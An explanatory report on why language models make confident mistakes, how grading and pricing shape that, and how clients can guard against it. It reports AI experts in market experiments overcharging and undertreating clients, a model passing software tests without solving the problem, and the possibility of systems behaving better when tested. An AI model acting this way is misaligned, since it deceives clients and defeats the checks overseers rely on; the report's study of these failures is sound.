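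## How training and pricing lead AI systems to make confident mistakes

If a language model's training data never mentioned loose hoses, the model is more likely to name a faulty part as the cause of a wet radiator than to answer "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call such plausible but false statements hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that limited training text leaves gaps in what a model has learned, and that the way developers grade models then trains them to fill those gaps with guesses.

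### What a model cannot learn from its data

Developers first train a model to produce text like its training data. The model learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays are arbitrary, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help the model predict another person's.

Kalai and colleagues use an idea from the mathematician Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts a model will get wrong. Suppose a mechanic has repaired 100 cars, and 20 of them had a fault she has seen only once. About 20% of the cars she repairs in the future will probably have a fault she has never seen. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage.

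The proof compares writing with a yes-or-no test. Someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and the model "accepts" each statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Roughly,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the test.

If the model has never seen a person's birthday, it can only guess in the test, so it is wrong half the time. The formula then implies that nearly all the dates it writes for that person will be wrong, as expected when 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

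The result assumes that everything in the training data is true, so real models may do worse. It also applies only to models that imitate their training data well. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory, published by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, a "fact" is anything the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it wrote something true that Wikipedia leaves out. The 2025 version avoids this by separating valid statements from errors at the start.

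### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers then train the model further and compare it with its rivals on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examined four benchmarks and found that none rewarded declining to answer.

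Under this kind of grading, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. A model should therefore always guess, however unsure it is.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering earns an average of

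p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The preprint prints 2, a slip that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.) The table shows the average score for answering. "I don't know" always scores 0.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
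|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

How answers are graded can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column is calculated from those results.

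| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −2.01 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −0.56 |

o4-mini scored two points higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Neither model was answering under such a penalty, so the last column does not show how they would have behaved under one.

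Some newer rankings are based on more than accuracy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual recall and hallucination, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 67%, but GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

Right-or-wrong grading resembles the equal markups in the garage because both reward guessing too much. But a guess in the garage paid the same as a diagnosis, while a benchmark gives credit only for right answers, so a model does gain from knowing more. The model is more like a mechanic who earns a fee for each successful repair, owes nothing for a failed one and gets nothing for sending the client to a specialist. She has a reason to become good at her job but no reason to admit that she can't fix a car.

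The proposed penalty works like the failure penalty in the garage. A benchmark can apply it because the benchmark has an answer key. A client who asks why his radiator is wet cannot tell whether the reply is correct, so the penalty has to change how the model answers before he uses the model.

### Whether better grading is enough

Training experiments suggest that changing the reward changes a model's habit of guessing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model that rarely declined a question, even when it could not answer correctly. For short questions, the reward gave the model one point for a right answer and one point for expressing uncertainty. After training, the model declined 55.2% of the questions on one benchmark and 27.5% on another, mostly questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

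With that reward alone, the model's best strategy would be to decline everything. The researchers prevented this by adding a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" likewise reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

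*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that this explanation assumes a model can represent facts and notice when one is missing. It argues that incentives may make a model guess less often but cannot give it a sense of what is true. The paper is right that penalties cannot supply missing knowledge, such as a birthday that never appeared in the training data. But the claim that models cannot notice their own gaps is too strong, because Qwen3-8B could hardly have declined mostly the right questions without some usable signal of its own uncertainty.

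Kalai and colleagues reproduce a result showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. The later training seems to have damaged a signal that the model already had. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) put the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions to models twice, first to measure their confidence and then with the option to decline. It concludes that confidence helps determine what the models do.

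The signal can still be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of the same scoring rule and notes that the rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that its confidence is accurate. Suppose a model is 80% confident but right only half the time. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, its confidence implies an expected score of 0.2, so it will answer, but it will score −1 on average. The model resembles the unskilled mechanic who overrates her skill and so acts on findings she should ignore.

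A model may also decline to answer more often without following the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tests open models with several wordings of the rule. In one, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing. This sets the same threshold as a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, so a model that applied both rules correctly would decline the same questions under each.

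It is unclear how much of the problem comes from missing knowledge and how much from the reward for guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them empirically. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest reply to each is different.

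### Computation as diagnostic effort

Even a model with a good sense of its own limits can be wrong because it did too little work. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. They take this to show that R1 is the better model for the task, but R1 also did more work on the question, so the comparison doesn't separate skill from effort.

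These intermediate steps are the closest an AI system comes to diagnostic effort. They take computing time, which the company that runs the model (the provider) pays for. The provider also sets the default limit on reasoning, and often hides the steps or shows only a summary. Whether or not the model can lie, the provider can have a financial motive that the model lacks, because it saves money by setting the limit too low. The model may still give the best answer it can within that limit.

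Suppose brief reasoning costs the provider 0.2 per question and is right 80% of the time, while long reasoning costs 1 and is right 95% of the time. If an error costs the client 20, long reasoning saves him 3 per question on average and costs the provider 0.8 more. The table compares a flat price of 2 per answer with a price of twice the computing cost.

| What the provider does | Profit at a flat price of 2 | Profit at twice the reported cost |
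|---|---|---|
| Brief reasoning | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Long reasoning | 1 | 1 |
| Brief reasoning, billed as long | no gain from misreporting | 1.8 |

When the price is flat, as it roughly is with a monthly subscription, the provider earns more by skimping on reasoning. When the client pays by the amount of reasoning, the provider earns more by doing too much of it, even on easy questions, and earns the most by billing for reasoning it never did. Garages can profit from repairs in the same three ways.

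| What the provider does | Counterpart in the garage |
|---|---|
| Reports more tokens than the model produced | Overcharging |
| Runs a cheaper model than the one the client paid for | Overcharging, and undertreatment if the cheaper model fails |
| Allows less reasoning than the question needs | Too little diagnostic effort |
| Runs more reasoning than the question needs | Overtreatment |

Many providers charge by the token, the piece of a word in which models read and write. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco et al., 2025) showed that this gives providers an incentive to misreport the number of tokens. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and a client who sees only the text cannot tell which way the model used. Charging by the character would remove this incentive.

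*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) examines the second abuse and finds that tests based only on a model's answers can miss subtle substitutions, such as a compressed version of the same model. Both papers mainly examine what a provider could get away with, so they are not evidence that cheating is common.

The first two abuses are fraud if the provider knows about them. Too little reasoning is harder to classify. A provider that sends easy questions to a cheaper model saves everyone money if it tells clients and sorts the questions well. If it sorts them badly, some clients get a hasty answer although nobody lied to them. A provider that cuts reasoning on all questions to save money, knowing that errors will rise, is careless like a mechanic who spends five minutes looking instead of forty. Clients can't tell these cases apart because the answers are equally fluent.

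Providers have reasons to be careful, since programmers notice when code does not run and outside testers publish rankings. But a provider could allow more reasoning when clients can check the answer than when they cannot, and the answers they cannot check are what make AI advice a credence good.

### AI experts in experimental markets

Two studies put AI systems in the role of the expert. Both use the rules and payoffs of the 2011 laboratory experiment, in which clients were equally likely to need a cheap or an expensive treatment. Each market has four experts and four clients, and a client who stays out of the market gets 1.6 points.

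*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in single-round markets. In the markets below with AI experts and human clients, the researcher prompted the AI to maximise the expert's earnings. The ranges cover three versions, in which the AI had seen no earlier results, results from AI markets, or results from human markets. Income is shown as a percentage of the maximum possible, and is 27% in a market with no trade.

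| Market | Clients who consulted an expert, no safeguards | Income, no safeguards | Clients who consulted an expert, liability | Income, liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, AI clients | 0% | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| Human experts, human clients | 66% | 61% | 78% | 84% |
| AI experts, human clients | 44–50% | 37–38% | 77–78% | 83–84% |

Without safeguards, the AI experts facing human clients gave everyone the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one, while only 15% to 20% of the human experts chose to overcharge. In the markets with AI clients, Erlei also tried prompting the AI expert to care about fairness or total earnings. Without safeguards, these prompts made its treatment mostly honest, but the AI clients could not see the prompts and still stayed away.

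When clients could see which treatment they got (verifiability), and the AI had seen data from human markets, it charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, a margin of 2 on each. Human clients came as often as they did to human experts. The AI then gave all of them the cheap treatment. The equal margins had removed the financial reason to cheat, as the theory requires, but the AI still did not choose treatments in the clients' interest.

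In a further experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to the AI, and most did. When they could also choose its objective, a small majority picked one that took the client's earnings into account. When clients could see the chosen objective, 80% consulted an expert, compared with 66% when they could not, and income was 74% of the maximum instead of 52%. The share of clients who chose an AI that maximised the expert's own earnings fell from 53% to 11%. Without a disclosure rule, experts as a group earned most when the AI maximised the expert's own earnings and its objective was hidden. The experts did not know that clients might see their choice, so the experiment does not show what they would have chosen if they had known.

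In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used GPT-5.1 for both experts and clients, and assigned the experts their objective. In single-round markets without safeguards, AI clients again stayed out of the market unless the experts were maximising total earnings and set very low prices. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most clients entered. The table shows how often experts in these longer markets undertreated clients with a major problem, alongside the 2011 results.

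| Expert | No safeguards | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (2011) | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| AI, no stated objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| AI, own earnings | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| AI, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| AI, total earnings | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

The safeguards that helped human clients did little here, while one sentence in the prompt nearly eliminated undertreatment. The safeguards failed partly because AI clients looked at how low prices were and ignored what the margins implied, so they kept buying from experts who undertreated them. They also crowded towards the cheapest offer, and an expert with any clients typically had about three of the four. The considerate experts, who maximised total earnings, lost money unless treatments were verifiable.

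Erlei and Meub's finding that AI markets were often more efficient than human ones, even with dishonest experts, is doubtful. If half of all clients have a major problem and experts undertreat all of those who do, a market can achieve only about 32% of the possible gains from trade on average. The reported figures for markets without safeguards are 47% when experts had no stated objective and 50% when they were selfish, so these markets probably had fewer major problems than the design intended.

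In both studies, the AI expert learns each client's problem for free and with 100% accuracy, so it cannot give a wrong treatment because of an honest misdiagnosis. The low rates for considerate experts therefore depend on perfect information. If the diagnosis were right only 80% of the time, an AI expert that always followed it would undertreat 20% of clients with a major problem, more than any of the considerate experts in the table.

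## What protects the client of an AI system that is confidently wrong

An AI system that diagnoses correctly 80% of the time misleads one client in five, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Clients can protect themselves by asking the system how sure it is, asking a second model, having a professional review the answer, relying on tests of the system, or insisting on an answer that a computer can check. The first helps only if the system reports its confidence honestly. The other four can catch a wrong answer whatever caused it, although a deceptive system could weaken some of them.

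### Stated confidence and abstention

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives 100 diagnoses, each with 90% confidence, about 90 of them are right.

A well-calibrated system can still be useless. Six in ten of the garage's clients need only a gasket, so a system that told every client "gasket, 60% sure" would be perfectly calibrated without using any information about the particular car. Confidence protects clients only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If it is, the system can abstain when its confidence is low, either by declining to answer or by referring the client elsewhere.

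Suppose a system gets 57 of 60 easy questions right and 28 of 40 hard ones. If it reports 95% confidence on the easy questions and 70% on the hard ones, a client who takes every answer below 90% to a mechanic avoids 12 of the 15 errors. He also makes 28 unnecessary trips. If the system reports 95% on everything, he makes no trips and avoids none of the errors.

Current models can detect some of their own errors, but not enough to protect the client. In the OpenAI results described earlier, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the questions and was still wrong on more than half of those it answered. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI medical advice, states that models cannot reliably signal uncertainty or the limits of their knowledge.

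Warnings from an AI system about someone else's work show a similar pattern. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied clinics in Nairobi where an AI tool marked each part of a clinician's work red, yellow or green. Independent doctors then looked for errors in the records. The table shows how often they found one, grouped by the tool's final flag.

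| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Ordering tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The flags ranked diagnoses and treatments in the right order, but did not indicate whether the tests were appropriate. One in five diagnoses with a green flag still contained a clinically meaningful error.

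Utah is testing abstention with real clients. In a pilot that began in January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions, and TechTarget reports that it passed 28% of cases to a doctor. It recommended renewal in the other 72%, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So doctors disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 6.5% of all cases. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so the state has started an independent review.

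Fixed rules can trigger a referral however confident the AI system is. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI system run by the company Legion in another Utah pilot must hand a client over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the client asks for a person. The system still has to detect the warning signs, but a client can ask for a person regardless of its assessment.

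Clients can check an AI system's stated confidence no better than they can check its diagnosis. An outsider can measure the system's calibration by collecting many answers and finding out which were right, but a client with only one answer cannot.

### A second model's opinion

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If the second model instead errs in 60% of the cases where the first does, both are wrong in 6%.

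The client may notice a problem if the two models give different wrong answers, so it also matters how often they give the same wrong answer. The table assumes 1,000 questions with four possible answers each. When both models are wrong, the first column assumes that each picks a wrong answer at random, and the second assumes that they pick the same one 60% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
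|---|---|---|
| Both models are wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 3 | 36 |
| The models disagree | 187 | 104 |

A client who accepts an answer whenever the models agree gets 36 wrong answers instead of 3. That is still much better than the 100 he would get from one model, provided he has a way to settle the disagreements.

The example assumes a 60% chance that the second model repeats the first one's mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one public leaderboard, where random choice would have produced agreement a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten possible answers per question, it was 42%, against 13% by chance.

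Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

Larger panels also share errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper on panels of AI judges, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, whose title summarizes the problem. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since models that all answer a question correctly would then all be marked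 wrong.

Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it would have given the same answers.

In medical advice, a second model from another company helps a little. Wu and colleagues had leading models revise either their own recommendations or another model's, and scores were 2.6 percentage points higher when they revised another model's. But the strength of the final reviewer mattered more, and some combinations did worse than the best model alone.

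A second model can expose a false claim, whatever caused it. But if the client tells both models he is sure the radiator is cracked, both may agree because he said so. As with human second opinions, he learns more if he describes the symptoms without mentioning the first diagnosis.

### Human review and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A doctor who would have reached the right diagnosis alone may accept a wrong one because an AI system suggests it confidently. The more reliable the system usually is, the less reason she has to expect an error in any one case.

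Researchers have to plant errors to measure automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which some doctors receive some faulty recommendations and others receive only correct ones. All the doctors had training in the use of AI. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, specifies ChatGPT-4o as the adviser.

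Comparing doctors who receive correct AI advice with doctors who receive faulty advice overstates the harm from the faulty advice. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time on their own, 85% with correct advice and 60% with faulty advice. The two advised groups differ by 25 points, but the faulty advice lowered accuracy by only 10. The other 15 points are the benefit of correct advice, which the second group did not receive. Measuring the two effects separately requires a third group that works without AI.

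*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, tests a prompt meant to make doctors match their scrutiny to the reliability of each recommendation. Making them more suspicious would not be enough, because doctors also reject good advice.

Wu and colleagues saw a lot of this in a trial with 101 American generalist doctors. Each doctor wrote treatment plans for six difficult cases: two with ordinary references but no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the doctors often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and doctors using AI still scored lower than leading AI systems working alone. Adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the doctors' plans would have produced higher scores than either the doctors' plans or the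 answers they got from GPT-5.4. The doctors and the model therefore made partly different mistakes, which makes human review worthwhile, but the doctors did not take full advantage of this.

Review also takes time, and nobody can see how carefully the reviewer does it. Suppose a system's recommendations are right 99 times in 100. A doctor who approves everything unread will agree with the system every time, while a perfect reviewer will agree 99% of the time. A high rate of agreement can therefore mean that the system is good or that the reviewer has stopped checking. A clinic could find out which by occasionally replacing a recommendation with a wrong one, and catching the error before it reaches the client if the reviewer approves it.

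Utah's AI office published a draft law on 24 November 2026 that defines meaningful review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) quotes the draft as requiring a licensed clinician to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. This would rule out approving outputs in bulk, but it cannot make the clinician think hard about each one.

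A careful reviewer can catch lies as well as mistakes if she has her own evidence. A mechanic who looks under the bonnet can see that a hose is loose, whatever the system's diagnosis of the radiator. A mechanic who reads only the system's summary can find contradictions in it, but not facts missing from it.

### Tests on cases with known answers

Wu and colleagues built a test called NOHARM from real questions that general doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They altered the details to protect the patients and selected 100 cases in ten specialties. For each case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. An AI system then wrote its advice as free text, and a grading program compared the advice with the doctors' ratings.

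Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could have caused severe harm. The lowest rates came from clinical tools that search medical references before they answer. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any model's advice, so a client without access to a specialist may still be better off using a model.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or referral. In this report's terms, severe errors were far more often undertreatment than overtreatment. Omissions are hard for a client to notice because an incomplete plan looks like a complete one.

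These rates do not measure how often AI advice injures people. The grading was strict and often counted a step as missing when the advice only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a system may not have treated as part of the question. In an earlier test that used the kind of questions patients ask, doctors rated between 5% and 13% of answers from four older chatbots as unsafe (*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, 2025).

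A model that scores well on a test may do worse on slightly different cases. Wu and colleagues added details that should not have changed the advice, such as an irrelevant earlier illness, and every model did worse. A developer can also train a model on the test itself. When the researchers deliberately trained the models on the published cases, the models became nearly perfect on those cases but not on the ones the researchers had kept secret.

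Testing therefore has to continue after clients start using a system. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

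These numbers are enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. The table shows how likely it is that no harmful error occurs in the first two stages, in which case even a perfect reviewer would have none to find.

| True rate of harmful errors | None in the first 100 patients | None in the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.2% | 82% | 37% |

For acne creams, that may be an acceptable risk. It would be less acceptable for a drug with a rare but fatal side effect.

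The conditions attached to the pilots also differ. Legion's system has to reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of that. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Under Nolla's 12-month contract, the state does not endorse the technology, and the company cannot disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's output (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). In October the state also announced that it would work with third-party evaluators, which should help where a company's own doctors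 judge its system.

Tests can measure a system's wrong answers without anyone deciding whether it was lying, but the tests can fail if the system behaves better when it detects them. Random checks on real cases are harder to game because reviewers choose the sample after the system has given its advice.

### Answers that a computer can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 is right.

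Computer-checked proofs protect the client in mathematics. An AI system writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a checking program rejects the proof unless every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps under fixed rules. The client doesn't have to know how confident the system was, how long it worked or whether it was trying to deceive him.

The checker guarantees only the statement as written. If a definition in it differs slightly from what the client meant, he can receive a valid proof of the wrong thing, so a person still has to read the statement. Automatic software tests guarantee less because they try only some of the possible inputs. A model can also learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, as one version of gpt-oss-120b in the reward-seeking experiments had done.

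Most advice cannot take this form. No program can derive from the client's description whether a particular car has a loose hose. Medicine has no axioms that settle whether a treatment is worth its risks, so NOHARM's doctors had to rate each option on a nine-point scale. The client also cannot tell from a successful repair whether he needed it.

A client can still ask for advice that he can partly check. For example, he can feel whether the upper hose is loose, even if he can't tell whether he needs a new radiator. If the system cites the repair manual, he can ask for the page and read it. A citation alone proves little, since a real source may not support the claim. Many clinical AI tools provide citations, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether the citations were accurate.

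### AI systems that check human experts

An AI system can also look for errors in a human expert's work. The Nairobi clinics that Korom and colleagues studied belong to Penda Health, whose patients mostly see clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship. A tool called AI Consult, based on GPT-4o, ran in the background while clinicians typed their notes. A green mark meant no concerns, yellow meant advice that clinicians could open or ignore, and red brought up a warning that they had to acknowledge. The clinicians made all the decisions.

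Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers the main seven-week period. Its error rates are approximate, calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

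| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Clinicians with the tool still made treatment errors in about half of their visits. But the tool prevented a diagnostic error in roughly one visit in 18 and a treatment error in roughly one in 14, while leaving all decisions to the clinicians. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

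Patients did not measurably benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. About 60% of patients did not respond to the follow-up call. Most of those who did had improved whichever clinician they saw, so better diagnosis could have improved this measure only slightly.

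The ratings also have weaknesses. The doctors who rated the visits saw only the written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to fill in missing details, so some of the improvement may come from fuller notes rather than better care. Two raters of the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters.

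Having the tool was not enough, as with the inspection checklist in the garage chain. In the first month, clinicians got training but little encouragement, and diagnostic and treatment errors did not fall significantly. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, about the same share as among clinicians who could not see the warnings. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

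Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer warnings. The share of visits that began with a red flag fell from 45% to 35%. They may have become better at their job or learned what to write to avoid warnings.

AI Consult can catch a careless or mistaken clinician. In one example, its warning led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. It protects patients less against a dishonest clinician, because it has only what she types to work from. If she wants to sell an antibiotic, she can record a fever that the patient never had.
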